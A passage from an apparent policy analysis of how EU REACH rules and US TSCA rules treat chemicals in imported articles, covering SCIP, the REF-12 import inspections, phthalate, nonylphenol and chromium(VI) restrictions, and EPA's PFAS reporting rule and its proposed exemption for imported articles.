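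Recyclers would also struggle to use SCIP even if its data were cleaner. A recycling plant receives mixed waste, often without labels and many years after the products were sold. To use a SCIP entry, a worker would have to identify the article, look it up, and set it aside. That is hardly worthwhile for a yoga mat in a bale of crushed plastic, though it may be for a large item such as a vehicle.

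The case for keeping SCIP rests more on its value to consumers and authorities. ECHA has always presented it as a tool for consumers as well as waste operators, and authorities have few alternatives. Under Article 33, sellers give information to buyers but not to authorities. In 2016 ECHA complained that, apart from the rules on Candidate List substances, there was no mechanism for collecting information on what imported articles contain, which made it hard to spot problems before they caused harm. If SCIP ends without a replacement, authorities will again depend mainly on Article 7(2) for reports of SVHCs in imported goods, and that article has a tonnage trigger and exemptions.

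Neither argument addresses a more basic weakness of SCIP, which is that firms can only report what they know. The pilot found that most suppliers had not passed on the name of the SVHC, and an importer who has not been told the name will not enter it in a database. SCIP is therefore likely to be most complete for firms that already manage their supply chains well, and least complete for the imports that authorities know least about. That weakens the case for treating it as a full record, though it may still help inspectors decide where to look.

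A possible successor to SCIP is the digital product passport, an electronic record that a buyer, inspector or recycler can open by scanning a code on the product. The EU's 2024 ecodesign regulation provides for these passports and allows them to include information on substances of concern. Because the code is on the product, the passport would solve part of the recycler's problem while the code is readable. But the EU is introducing passports one product group at a time, so if it repealed SCIP early, many articles would be in neither system for a time. The passport will also depend on the same suppliers for its information.

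The Commission cannot repeal SCIP alone, since the duty is in the EU's waste directive, which only the European Parliament and the Council can amend. Both have been willing to loosen other waste rules. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announces that on 1 December 2026 they agreed on a regulation that suspends some extended producer responsibility rules, which make producers responsible for their products as waste.

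### Import checks in 2024

The Forum's largest recent inspection of imports is REF-12, the twelfth in a series of joint enforcement projects. During 2024, inspectors and customs officers in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imported substances, mixtures and articles. About half of the products came from China. ECHA published the results in December 2025 in *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles*.

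Inspectors checked the registration of 1,211 substances, either on their own or in mixtures. About a third did not need registration, for example because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Of the 803 that did, 146 (18%) failed the check. Nearly all of these were unregistered, but in two cases the company had registered the substance and imported more than the registration covered.

The rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for substances in mixtures. The Forum suggested that importers of mixtures lacked either the knowledge or the willingness to comply. A trader who buys drums of acetone knows what is in them, but one who buys a cleaning product has to find out the recipe, work out how much of each ingredient arrives in a year, and check whether anyone has registered each one. The foreign supplier may not want to reveal the recipe. Much the same difficulties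 persuaded lawmakers to impose lighter duties on articles, and the failure rate for mixtures suggests that these difficulties are real. Lawmakers still imposed the full duty on chemicals that arrive as a liquid or a powder.

Inspectors found that 25 of 89 substances from the United Kingdom, or 28%, failed the registration check. The Forum's likely explanation is Brexit, which invalidated registrations held by British companies unless they transferred them to a firm in the EU or someone there registered again. A substance could therefore fail because the EU's border had moved, even if the substance and the plant that made it had not changed.

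REF-12 covered articles through checks on restrictions, which limit or ban a substance in a product regardless of how many tonnes the company imports. Inspectors made 1,329 restriction checks and found a breach in 214 (16%). The breach rate was 17% for articles (196 of 1,168) and 11% for mixtures.

Most of these articles were jewellery. Inspectors checked 780 items of jewellery, and 142 failed, mainly because of nickel, followed by cadmium and lead. Other failures included 10 of 60 plastic shoes, which had phthalates above the limit, 4 of 9 plastic bath accessories, and 7 of 28 samples of radio-controlled model car parts, which contained asbestos. The asbestos result is surprising because the ban has been fully in force since 2005. Inspectors established it from the importers' own documents.

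Some articles from the earlier pilot would now be illegal to sell. In 2017, sellers of plastic shoes softened with DEHP, the most common phthalate in the pilot, mainly had to tell their customers about it. By 2024, inspectors treated more than 0.1% DEHP in shoes as a breach of a restriction.

REF-12 covered registration of substances and mixtures, restrictions, and authorisation, for which there were only 21 relevant cases. It did not check compliance with Article 7(2) or Article 33, so the EU's biggest recent project on imports doesn't show whether importers notify SVHCs in articles. The small pilot remains the better evidence on that.

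### Reading the failure rates

The rates from the two projects look comparable, but each has a different group underneath it.

| Check | What the rate is a share of | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: informing business customers | Articles supplied to businesses in which inspectors had already found an SVHC above 0.1% | 89% |
| Pilot: informing consumers | Articles supplied to consumers in which inspectors had already found an SVHC above 0.1% | 56% |
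| REF-12: registration, substances on their own | Imported substances that needed registration | 7% |
| REF-12: registration, substances in mixtures | Imported substances that needed registration | 32% |
| REF-12: restrictions, articles | Imported articles that inspectors chose to check | 17% |
| REF-12: restrictions, mixtures | Imported mixtures that inspectors chose to check | 11% |

The 89% in the first row shows how often firms that had an SVHC to disclose failed to disclose it. Dividing the same 40 breaches by all 682 articles in the pilot gives about 6%, which is how often inspectors targeting risky products found an undisclosed SVHC in a sale to a business.

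Articles face no general duty to register, so most of them could not have failed the check that mixtures failed so often. The plasticiser in imported flooring would pass REF-12 as long as no restriction covered it, even if no one had registered it. The gap between the 32% for mixtures and the 17% for articles therefore doesn't show that importers of articles are more law-abiding.

The Enforcement Forum warns that its results do not necessarily represent the whole market. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) describes the controls as "targeted". Inspectors checked where they expected to find violations, and each country chose its own targets. Belgium reported 428 controls and Estonia 9.

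The results also depend on what inspectors can measure cheaply. A handheld X-ray instrument can detect metals in jewellery within moments, but phthalates have no comparably quick test, and the Forum thinks this may be one reason authorities checked only 136 toys for them. Inspectors usually checked each piece of jewellery for nickel, cadmium and lead. With other products, they tended not to test one item for several substances, which the Forum thinks was probably partly because of the cost of laboratory analysis.

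Trends in inspection results can be hard to interpret, as with metals in jewellery. The share of items that failed for nickel rose from 5–8% in three earlier Forum projects to 20% in REF-12, while the share that failed for cadmium fell from 12–16% to 5%. The Forum suggested that better access to screening instruments might explain the rise for nickel, but noted that the same instruments detect cadmium and lead, for which there was no such rise.

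### Enforcement without a revision of REACH

On 27 April 2026 the Commission dropped the general revision of REACH, which might have brought stricter rules on articles. The one-tonne threshold and the exemption for registered uses therefore stay as they are. The decision also leaves no obvious route into law for a possibility ECHA raised in 2016, extending Article 7(2) from SVHCs to all hazardous substances. ECHA thought authorities should first deal with poor compliance with the existing duty.

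The remaining step is to enforce the present rules better. In June 2026, ECHA published a review of REACH covering 2021 to 2025. According to the consultancy CIRS Group's summary, *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, authorities carried out more than 20,000 inspections in ten coordinated projects over that period and trained more than 1,000 inspectors. ECHA still wanted member states to show more leadership and commit more resources.

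According to the same summary, importers and only representatives (the EU agents of foreign manufacturers) now account for 81% of registrations, while the share of EU manufacturers has declined. The volume trigger evidently does apply to many foreign chemicals when they arrive as substances or in mixtures.

REF-12 suggests that border checks can be effective when authorities find a breach in time. When inspectors identified a non-compliant product before customs released it, 88% of the goods never entered the market and another 8% entered only after the importer had corrected the problem. This is a much stronger result than the written advice that was the usual response in the pilot. But about half of the controls took place after release, including most registration controls, for which inspectors typically asked customs for records of past imports and followed up later.

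Cooperation between customs and chemical inspectors helped. For restrictions, the most productive method was for inspectors to describe a risky type of shipment in advance and customs to hold anything that matched. Customs officers who checked registration on their own found no breaches in 23 attempts. They know the goods and the traders but are not specialists in REACH.

Most of the Forum's proposals are practical and do not require amending REACH. The Forum asked the Commission to help pay for expensive tests, support customs laboratories, treat jewellery as a higher risk at the border, and raise repeated failures with the governments of exporting countries.

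Its most specific request was for more detailed customs codes. Every import has a code for its product type, which authorities use to decide which shipments to stop. Many chemicals subject to authorisation have their own code, so inspectors can find them in the data. Articles are classified by what they are, such as shoes or imitation jewellery, and the code usually doesn't show which chemicals they contain. Importers can add a certificate code declaring that REACH restrictions do not apply to a product, but inspectors found companies using it incorrectly. More precise codes would help authorities find the kinds of product that often fail, but they would still have to test the products themselves.

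## Substances controlled in EU factories but allowed in imported goods

Registration and notification give authorities information about a chemical. Authorisation goes further by barring firms from using a listed substance without permission. But it covers only use inside the EU, so it does not apply to a factory in Vietnam that makes flooring. An EU factory may therefore need permission for a process that a foreign competitor can carry out without that permission before shipping the product to the EU.

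### What an EU factory needs and an importer does not

The Commission can move a substance of very high concern (SVHC) from the Candidate List to the Authorisation List, Annex XIV of REACH. Each entry has a cut-off date, called the sunset date. A medical device regulation on EUR-Lex restates the rule that a firm may not use the substance after that date without an authorisation. No minimum tonnage applies.

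From 21 February 2015, EU factories needed an authorisation for most uses of the phthalate DEHP, including softening flooring, but a wholesaler could import finished flooring containing DEHP without one. At most, the wholesaler had to notify ECHA and tell customers that the flooring contained DEHP.

Having to seek authorisation puts EU factories at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the word "authorisation" suggests. ECHA's *Annex XV Restriction Report* (2025) on chromium explains that applicants had to show they had no viable alternative and, in many cases, submit a plan for finding one. ECHA's committees examined virtually all of these applications, and almost all succeeded. The main burdens on an EU factory are the cost of applying, a long wait, and the risk that the permission will run out.

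One remedy would be to require importers to apply for authorisation too. Führ and colleagues, who describe the rules on articles as "a foreign body" in REACH, discuss extending the authorisation requirement to substances of very high concern (SVHCs) in imported articles. This would require an amendment to REACH.

### The repair in Article 69(2)

REACH already partly addresses this gap. Under Article 69(2), once a substance's cut-off date has passed, ECHA must consider whether its use in articles poses a risk that is not adequately controlled. If ECHA finds such a risk, it must propose a restriction. Two of ECHA's committees then give opinions, one on the risk and one on the costs and benefits, and the Commission decides with the member states whether to change the law.

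Unlike an authorisation, a restriction can apply to a substance's sale as well as its use. According to the European Commission's page on restrictions, conditions on placing a substance on the market cover both domestic production and imports. These conditions can also cover substances in articles, even if nobody has to register those substances.

The remedy is slow by design, because ECHA's duty begins only after EU factories have lost the freedom to use the substance. Article 69(2) also sets no deadline for ECHA to finish considering the matter. ECHA must find a risk that is not adequately controlled, and an advantage for importers over EU factories is not enough on its own.

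ECHA's *Annex XV report* (2022) on ten less common phthalates is one such review. Nobody had applied for authorisation to use any of them. According to CIRS Group's *ECHA believes the uses of ten phthalates have been largely phased out*, SCIP database entries indicated that nine of the ten were present only in imported articles, probably in volumes below one tonne. SCIP does not record tonnage, so the volume is inferred. Still, the review found the pattern expected from the asymmetry, in which EU use had ended but imports remained, though on a very small scale.

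Article 69(2) produces few proposals. In July 2024 the European Commission's *Rolling List of (groups of) substances for restriction* (2024) showed none in preparation and one planned, for three lead chromate compounds, with its timing undecided. The same list included seven restrictions that the Commission itself expected to request from ECHA. A proposal on 2,4-dinitrotoluene, another substance subject to authorisation, was then awaiting a decision, and a restriction on articles containing it followed in 2026. Most restrictions come through other routes. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions of all kinds adopted since 2022 and 6 more in the final stages.

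### Phthalates: from authorisation to an import ban

The best-documented case concerns DEHP and three related plasticisers, DBP, BBP and DIBP, all of which can harm reproduction. The preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/2005* (2018) gives the dates.

In 2011, before the cut-off date, Denmark proposed restricting the four phthalates in articles. The Commission declined, saying the available data did not show a risk from combined exposure. People take in these substances from many sources at once, including food, house dust, indoor air and objects that children put in their mouths, so a case based on any single product was likely to look weak.

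ECHA and Denmark submitted a new proposal on 1 April 2016, thirteen months after the cut-off date. This time they had urine samples from DEMOCOPHES, an EU-wide project that measured how much of the four phthalates people had absorbed. Both committees supported the restriction in 2017. The Commission adopted it on 17 December 2018, and it took effect for most articles after 7 July 2020.

EU factories had therefore needed permission for almost five years and five months before the general ban reached imported articles. The delay had no single cause. ECHA took about 13 months to prepare the proposal, the committee stage lasted 17, the Commission needed almost 16 to adopt the law, and firms then had nearly 19 months to adjust. It could have been longer, since the committee on costs and benefits had thought a transition of 36 months reasonable. Cars and aircraft got until 7 January 2024, almost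 nine years after the cut-off date. (Toys and childcare articles had been under an earlier ban on three of the four.)

The new limit is 0.1% of the weight of the plasticised material, for the four phthalates singly or combined. It applies at any tonnage and does not exempt registered uses. If DEHP makes up a fifth of the weight of the wholesaler's flooring, the flooring contains 200 times the limit, and the wholesaler may not sell any of it. The restriction exempts goods used only outdoors, unless the plastic is in prolonged contact with skin, which includes continuous contact of more than ten minutes a day. So bicycle grips softened with DEHP are illegal too.

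The law has closed the content gap for flooring and grips, although inspectors still find phthalates in imported shoes. The gap remains for exempt goods. A plastic part for farm machinery that nobody touches for long may contain DEHP wherever it was made, but an EU factory needs an authorisation to make it and a foreign factory does not. The same could happen with medical devices, because the restriction exempts them and the Commission has also brought DEHP in medical devices under authorisation. It first set the cut-off date for May 2025 and has since moved it to 2030. Unless another rule changes this, EU makers of blood bags will then need an authorisation to use DEHP, and foreign makers will not.

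### Nonylphenol ethoxylates: a restriction that missed imports

A restriction covers imported articles only if lawmakers write it that way, and for many years the EU restriction on nonylphenol ethoxylates did not cover them. Textile mills use these detergents to wash and treat cloth. The detergents break down in water into nonylphenol, which is toxic to aquatic life and can disrupt fish hormones.

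Since January 2005 EU law has barred textile processors from using the detergents at 0.1% or more, except in processes that keep them out of waste water. The rule cleaned up the waste water from EU mills but set no limit for residues in finished cloth. Mills elsewhere went on using the detergents, and some of the residue stayed in clothing imported into the EU. Households rinsed it out in their washing machines, and part of it passed through sewage works into rivers. Führ and colleagues note more generally that substances released from articles during washing impair the fertility of fish.

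Article 69(2) did not require ECHA to look at the imports, because the control on EU mills was a restriction and not an authorisation. Sweden, a member state, instead proposed a limit for the textiles themselves. The EU adopted one in January 2016 and gave firms five years to adapt. Since 3 February 2021, new textiles that people can be expected to wash in water may not contain 0.01% or more of the detergents by weight. The rule for imported clothing took effect sixteen years after the rule for EU mills, a gap three times as long as for the phthalates.

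The textile limit also affects foreign production to some extent, because the detergent is a processing aid that leaves a trace in the cloth. A mill in Bangladesh can comply by switching to another detergent, which protects the river beside the mill as well as rivers in the EU. But it can also comply by rinsing the cloth more thoroughly, which washes the detergent into the local river.

### Chromium plating

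Chromium trioxide is a compound of hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI), a form of the metal that causes lung cancer when workers inhale it. Factories dissolve it in water to make chromic acid, which they use to plate taps, car trim and machine parts. The EU added it to the Authorisation List in April 2013, and firms then submitted more applications than the system could handle. *Authorisation and Restrictions* (Doyle, 2025) reports that 55% of the 585 uses for which firms had sought authorisation by June 2025 involved chromium(VI). About 2,000 companies in the EU use such compounds. Many relied on a single authorisation, held by their suppliers, that the Court of Justice annulled.

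In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to design a restriction that could replace authorisation for these substances. ECHA submitted its proposal on 11 April 2025. It would ban the use of thirteen groups of chromium(VI) compounds except in six categories of use, including plating on metal and plating on plastic. Firms in those categories would have to keep workers' exposure and emissions to air and water below set limits. ECHA assessed three options of increasing strictness and asked companies how they would respond.

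| | Worker limit for metal plating / plastic plating (µg per m³ of air) | Metal platers that would close or relocate | Plastic platers that would close or relocate | All chromium(VI) users that would close or relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 / 1 | 0% | 2% | about 0% |
| Option 2 | 1 / 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Option 3 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 17% | 28% | 22% |

ECHA estimates that the EU has 1,191 metal-plating and 96 plastic-plating companies, or 1,287 in total. Applying the percentages to these numbers gives about 2 platers under option 1, 64 under option 2 and 229 under option 3. Option 1 has little effect because 5 µg is already the EU's general workplace limit. The overall figure for option 2 is higher than the figure for platers mainly because it includes firms that apply primers and other surface treatments, many of them for aircraft.

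ECHA rejected option 3 as disproportionate and drafted legal text for the other two. Its committee on costs and benefits has since agreed a draft opinion, which was open for comment from 17 June to 17 August 2026, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). Eurospace (2026), the trade association of the European space industry, expected the final opinion in November 2026. The Commission and member states then have to decide.

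### How strong is the evidence on relocation?

Industry has long warned that strict rules on chromium will drive plating out of the EU. ECHA's figures are often the best evidence available for that claim, but they are predictions. They also count closures and relocations together. If a plater in Italy closes and its customers switch to one in Poland, the plating stays in the EU. ECHA expects a good deal of this under option 2, where compliant EU firms would take over some of the business. Under option 3, it expects imports to meet most of the lost demand.

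The closest available proxy for past relocation is the use of chromium trioxide in the EU, which fell by about half between 2010 and 2022. Some firms found alternatives and others closed operations in the EU, but ECHA cannot say how much each contributed to the decline. EU trade statistics do not settle the question either, because they have no separate data on these compounds.

Substitution clearly accounts for part of the fall, so a halving of chromium use does not prove that half the plating has moved abroad. Car makers told ECHA that they had stopped using chromium(VI) in primers and paints, and German companies that plate plastic car parts have begun to switch to trivalent chromium, a less hazardous form. An aircraft manufacturer reported that it had approved alternatives for plating and several other treatments, though the European aerospace association replied that it had not heard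 of such an advance. Eurospace, which opposes the strictest limits, acknowledges that use has fallen significantly under authorisation.

The forecasts also have weaknesses. ECHA received evidence from 675 companies, about a third of all users, and acknowledges that they may differ from those that did not respond. In some categories, very few companies responded. ECHA puts the cost of firms giving up chromium under option 1 at €191 million over 20 years, but it based €166 million of that on answers from three companies and the other €25 million on answers from one.

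Respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Among firms that use primers and similar coatings, 41% said they would stop using chromium(VI) under option 2. ECHA suspects that some did not realise they could meet the limit by giving workers better respirators. If half of the firms that exceed the limit with their present respirators could comply this way, the cost of giving up chromium(VI) in that category would fall from €1.4 billion to about €340 million.

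A firm facing a new rule also has a reason to overstate the harm it will cause. To address this, ECHA's second survey also had companies predict how others in their sector would respond, and ECHA gave more weight to those whose predictions were accurate, a method meant to make honesty the best strategy. It found no clear bias. ECHA also argues that a firm with a good alternative has good reason to say so, since a strict rule would then hurt its rivals more. That argument is persuasive for a firm that is ahead of its competitors, but less so for the many firms that are not, because all of them would gain from looser limits.

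ECHA acknowledges that some critics also distrust the companies' accounts of alternatives, because the information came mostly from applicants who wanted to keep using chromium. It responds that its committees checked nearly all of these applications. Its cost figures also give reason for caution about the predicted closures. For the average firm, giving up chromium would cost at least ten times as much as the technical measures needed to comply, so ECHA expects companies to invest wherever they can, and thinks some that predicted they would stop may find a way to continue.

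These doubts matter for the choice of limits. ECHA estimates that the restriction could prevent up to 195 cancer cases a year, according to AIHA (2025), an American association of workplace health specialists. ECHA values the health benefits of option 2 at €1.07 billion over 20 years and puts the costs at €3.2 billion. But €2.55 billion of the costs comes from firms that would close, relocate or substitute, and €680 million from measures to reduce exposure and emissions. If most of the firms that predicted they would stop complied instead, the benefits might well exceed the costs, although those firms would then have compliance costs too.

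Eurospace disagreed in its comments of August 2026, calling option 3 and a further proposal from ECHA's risk committee clearly disproportionate and arguing that nobody had fully assessed the effects along supply chains. Its concern about supply chains is reasonable, because a rocket or satellite may depend on one small firm that treats a particular part. A few departures could therefore do a lot of damage, but this doesn't show that many firms would leave.

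On this evidence, some relocation is likely if the limits become very strict, but little is likely under option 1. The evidence does not prove that the rules so far have caused large-scale relocation.

### Why a restriction cannot reach the plating bath

The EU restricted DEHP in flooring, but if a tap factory moved from the EU to a country with weaker rules, a similar restriction on chromium(VI) in imported taps would not restore the lost protection.

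DEHP stays in the vinyl, so a legal limit can exclude it, but chromium(VI) is changed during plating. A plant dips the tap in a bath of chromic acid and passes an electric current through it, which turns the dissolved chromium(VI) into a layer of chromium metal. The metal does not have the hazard of the acid, and the finished tap may contain no chromium(VI) at all. By then, workers have breathed the mist above the bath, and people near the plant have been exposed to what escaped. A limit on chromium(VI) in taps would therefore still allow taps made in dangerous workshops.

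Some treatments do leave chromium(VI) in the finished part. Anti-corrosion primers contain it, and the thin protective films on aluminium parts may too. In these cases, limiting what a part may contain can change how factories treat it. According to ECHA, European car makers attribute the end of chromium(VI) in their paints and primers to the EU's directive on end-of-life vehicles, which bans chromates in car components. A supplier abroad that uses such paint cannot meet the ban, because the chromium stays in the paint on the part.

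The proposed chromium restriction regulates workplaces and emissions in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), where inspectors can measure the air and waste water. It does not address imported goods such as taps plated abroad with chromium(VI). ECHA acknowledges that if plating moves to countries that protect workers less well, which economists call pollution havens, there could be more cancers worldwide than if the EU had done nothing. It also doubts whether EU firms that have paid to switch to safer processes could compete with imported goods treated with chromium(VI).

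To cover the tap, the EU would need a rule about how the factory made it, like the one it already applies to the carbon emitted in making some imports. Inspectors would have to rely on records from the foreign factory or on someone who had visited it.

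## How US law exempts imported articles

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US chemicals law, defines "manufacture" to include import (section 3(9), 15 U.S.C. 2602(9)). A company that imports drums of a chemical therefore has the same duties as a US plant that makes it. On a broad reading, a wholesaler that imports vinyl flooring is also a manufacturer of the plasticiser in it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers TSCA, took this broad view for decades, according to *TSCA PFAS Reporting* (Bergeson, Engler and Schmit, 2025).

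In practice the wholesaler has had little to do, because EPA exempted imported articles from its main regulations. EPA can set these exemptions aside, and since 2020 it has made three notable attempts to regulate what imported articles contain.

### New chemicals and periodic reports

EPA's definition of an article, at 40 CFR 704.3, resembles the EU's but is easier to meet, because an object's function need only depend "in whole or in part" on its shape or design. Fluids and particles never count as articles.

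Section 5 of TSCA covers new chemicals, meaning those not on EPA's inventory of chemicals in US commerce. A firm must generally send EPA a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. EPA then reviews the risks and may impose conditions. Under 40 CFR 720.22(b)(1), an importer does not need to file this notice if the chemical arrives as part of an article.

Suppose a foreign company invents a new plasticiser. A US flooring factory generally cannot buy it until someone has filed a notice and EPA has finished its review, but a wholesaler can immediately import finished flooring that contains it. EPA may never learn that the plasticiser is in the country. TSCA has no general counterpart to the EU's duty to notify substances of very high concern (SVHCs) in articles.

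Chemical Data Reporting is the closest US counterpart to the EU's volume trigger. Every four years, firms report the chemicals they made or imported in large amounts. Under 40 CFR 711.8, the threshold is 25,000 pounds (about 11.3 tonnes) a year at a single site, or 2,500 pounds for chemicals already subject to certain EPA actions. Under 40 CFR 711.10(b), a chemical imported as part of an article does not count.

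The 50 tonnes of plasticiser in the flooring example is about 110,000 pounds. A firm that imported that much in drums through one warehouse would bring in more than four times the threshold amount. If the plasticiser arrived in finished flooring instead, the firm would have nothing to report, and EPA's national totals would leave out all 50 tonnes.

### Significant new use rules

EPA can bring articles back under review with a significant new use rule. Under section 5(a)(2) of TSCA, it can designate a significant new use of a chemical, and any firm that wants to begin that use must notify EPA at least 90 days ahead and wait for a decision. Articles are normally exempt from this requirement too, under 40 CFR 721.45(f), but EPA can remove that exemption in the rule for a particular chemical.

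Since Congress overhauled TSCA in 2016, section 5(a)(5) has allowed EPA to require notices for a chemical in articles only if the agency finds that a "reasonable potential for exposure" through those articles justifies the notices.

EPA's 2020 rule on long-chain PFAS is an example. PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a large family of synthetic chemicals used to repel water, grease and stains. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that some PFAS hardly break down, and most people in the United States have been exposed to them, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements for Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*. Eight large producers had agreed to phase out one group, the long-chain PFAS, by the end of 2015. Other producers abroad had not, so the same chemicals could still enter the country in finished goods.

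EPA proposed a rule in January 2015 that would have covered imported articles broadly. Congress changed the law while the proposal was pending, and EPA then narrowed the proposal. The final rule of 27 July 2020, at 40 CFR 721.10536, covers imported articles if certain long-chain PFAS are part of a surface coating, as well as a related group of PFAS in carpets. A company that wants to import textiles with such a coating must now notify EPA first. In January 2021 EPA issued guidance that interpreted "coating" narrowly, but it withdrew the guidance that June.

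A rule of this kind can stop an abandoned use from coming back, but it gives EPA little information about goods that are already arriving, because a continuing use does not count as new. The finding that Congress requires also depends on evidence about exposure from articles, which the exemptions from EPA's main reporting rules make harder to get.

### The flame retardant that electronics makers could not trace

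In January 2021 EPA went further and banned a chemical, PIP (3:1), in articles. PIP (3:1), short for phenol, isopropylated phosphate (3:1), makes plastics less flammable and more flexible. It also persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Congress had ordered EPA in 2016 to act quickly on chemicals with those properties.

EPA published its ban on PIP (3:1) on 6 January 2021, at 40 CFR 751.407. With some exceptions, firms could not process or distribute the chemical, or products containing it, after 8 March 2021. Like an EU restriction, the ban applied to both domestic and imported goods and had no minimum tonnage.

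Companies had 61 days to comply. Electronics makers told EPA that the chemical might be in phones, laptops and factory equipment, but that they could not say which ones. Many had not taken part in the consultation on EPA's 2019 proposal because they did not know it affected them.

EPA postponed the general ban on articles three times, for a total of more than three and a half years. On 8 March 2021, the day of the deadline, it promised not to enforce the ban on articles for 180 days. In September 2021 it moved the deadline to 8 March 2022, and in March 2022 it moved it again, to 31 October 2024. A further revision in November 2024 added exclusions and delayed the ban until the 2030s for some equipment, including equipment for making semiconductors.

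The manufacturers probably did not know what was in their products, since the company that mixed the flame retardant into a laptop's plastic may be several suppliers away from the laptop maker. European inspectors had found similar gaps in the information suppliers pass on.

Even so, tracing may be possible. Electronics makers already tracked chemicals that other laws restricted, but before 2021 they had little reason to ask about PIP (3:1). They started asking once they faced a ban. By 2024 EPA had enough information to set different deadlines for different kinds of equipment, so someone must have found out where the chemical was. Sixty-one days was far too short for a supply chain with many tiers. The postponements suggest that the search takes years, and that companies seldom begin it until a law gives them a reason to.

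### The PFAS reporting rule

In December 2019, Congress ordered EPA to collect data on PFAS from "each person who has manufactured" these chemicals since the start of 2011. EPA's first proposal, in June 2021, covered article importers and had none of the usual exemptions. EPA expected it to cost industry $10.8 million. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2023) reports that by the final version the estimate had risen to $800–843 million, depending on the discount rate.

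EPA's final rule, *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023), still covered article importers. A company that imported PFAS in articles at any time from 2011 to 2022 had to report, however little PFAS the articles contained. Even byproducts and impurities counted, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Adopts PFAS Reporting Requirements Applicable to Article Importers and Chemical Manufacturers* (2023). EPA had identified at least 1,462 PFAS that the rule might cover.

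Importers had to report only what they knew or could "reasonably ascertain", which includes what a reasonable person in the same position might be expected to know. Sidley read this as a duty to make inquiries. EPA also offered article importers a shorter form on which they could use generic names for the PFAS. A foreign supplier that wanted to keep a chemical's identity secret could send that information directly to EPA while the importer completed the rest of the report, according to a consultancy's guide, *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting and Recordkeeping*.

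No company has yet had to file a report, because EPA has postponed the start three times.

| EPA's decision | Start of reporting | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 12 November 2024 | Original date |
| September 2024 | 11 July 2025 | Reporting software not ready |
| May 2025 | 13 April 2026 | Software still not ready, and EPA was planning to change the rule |
| April 2026 | 31 January 2027, or 60 days after a new final rule takes effect, whichever is earlier | Time to answer comments on the changes |

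Meanwhile, a coalition of chemical companies petitioned EPA on 2 May 2025 to narrow the rule by adding the exemptions usual in other TSCA reporting rules, including one for articles, according to National Law Review's *EPA Submits Proposed Rule Revising TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS to OMB* (2025). The coalition withdrew the petition two weeks later, but that November EPA proposed nearly everything the coalition had requested.

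### The proposal to exempt imported articles

EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) proposes to exempt PFAS in imported articles entirely. It would also exempt PFAS below 0.1% of a mixture or article, most impurities, some byproducts, certain intermediates that never leave the equipment, and small quantities for research. The rule would still cover the period from 2011 to 2022.

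EPA expected these changes to save companies $786–843 million, nearly the whole cost of the 2023 rule. About 90% of the savings would go to small businesses. An estimated 127,469 small importers of articles would no longer have to comply, leaving about 255 firms to report.

In April 2026 EPA changed only the start date of the submission period for PFAS reports. *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, an analysis by Beveridge & Diamond, stresses that the exemption for imported articles was not yet final. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) reports nearly 600 individual comments on the November proposal and more than 8,500 from mail-in campaigns. The agency expected to finish the new rule well before the end of January 2027.

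Senate Democrats tried to undo this third delay, but their resolution failed 48 to 50 on 5 August 2026 (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Borst attributes the delays to an outdated reporting website that could not handle so many submissions. Congress had given EPA $17 million to update it.

EPA does not seem to have issued the new final rule. *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule* (Bergeson, 2026), a memo dated 20 November 2026, still described the exemptions as proposed. A rule would have had to take effect before 2 December 2026 to make reporting start earlier. Unless EPA acts before 31 January 2027, reporting will therefore begin that day under the 2023 terms, which include article importers. Most companies will have six months to report, and small manufacturers that report only as article importers will have twelve.

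### What importers know

EPA argues that article importers are unlikely to have the information they would have to report. In 2023 it assumed that only 10% of small article importers would find anything to report after searching their records, so the other 90% would pay for a search and file nothing.

EPA's figures can support arguments for or against the exemption. The small businesses would save an average of about $5,500 to $6,000 each. Divided among only the 10% of importers with something to report, the savings come to $55,000 to $60,000 per report, a high price for what might be a generic chemical name and a rough quantity. But 10% of 127,469 is about 12,700 companies, some 50 times the number that would report under the proposal, so EPA would exempt most of the companies able to tell it something about PFAS.

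The argument that importers can't know what their goods contain is much stronger for old imports than for new ones. A company that imported raincoats in 2012 may have changed suppliers several times and thrown away the records, but it could ask this year's supplier about this year's coats. The case of PIP (3:1) suggests that importers can eventually get answers to such questions. The PFAS rule is a one-time exercise covering past imports, however, so EPA did not have to decide what importers could find out in future.

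EPA justifies the 0.1% threshold in a similar way, arguing that for most of the reporting period, neither US safety data sheets nor the EU's 0.1% test for articles would have told importers about smaller amounts. The limits of other disclosure laws therefore also limit what EPA asks for. EPA also wrongly dates the first EU listings of PFAS to 2019. ECHA had put PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS, on the Candidate List in 2013, so some importers could have received notices for most of the period.

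EPA considered a threshold of 1% and rejected it partly because PFAS are typically present in mixtures at low concentrations. The 0.1% threshold raises the same concern. A company that imported 5,000 tonnes of a cleaning product containing 0.05% PFAS would bring in 2.5 tonnes of PFAS without having to report them.

Some companies asked for a minimum volume of 2,500 pounds, as in Chemical Data Reporting. EPA did not propose one, because even small quantities of PFAS may persist in the environment and it wanted to know which PFAS companies had made. That is a good reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the exemption for articles. A US plant that made ten kilograms of a PFAS for sale in 2015 would have to report it, while a company that imported ten tonnes of the same chemical in coats would not.

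### What upstream makers would report

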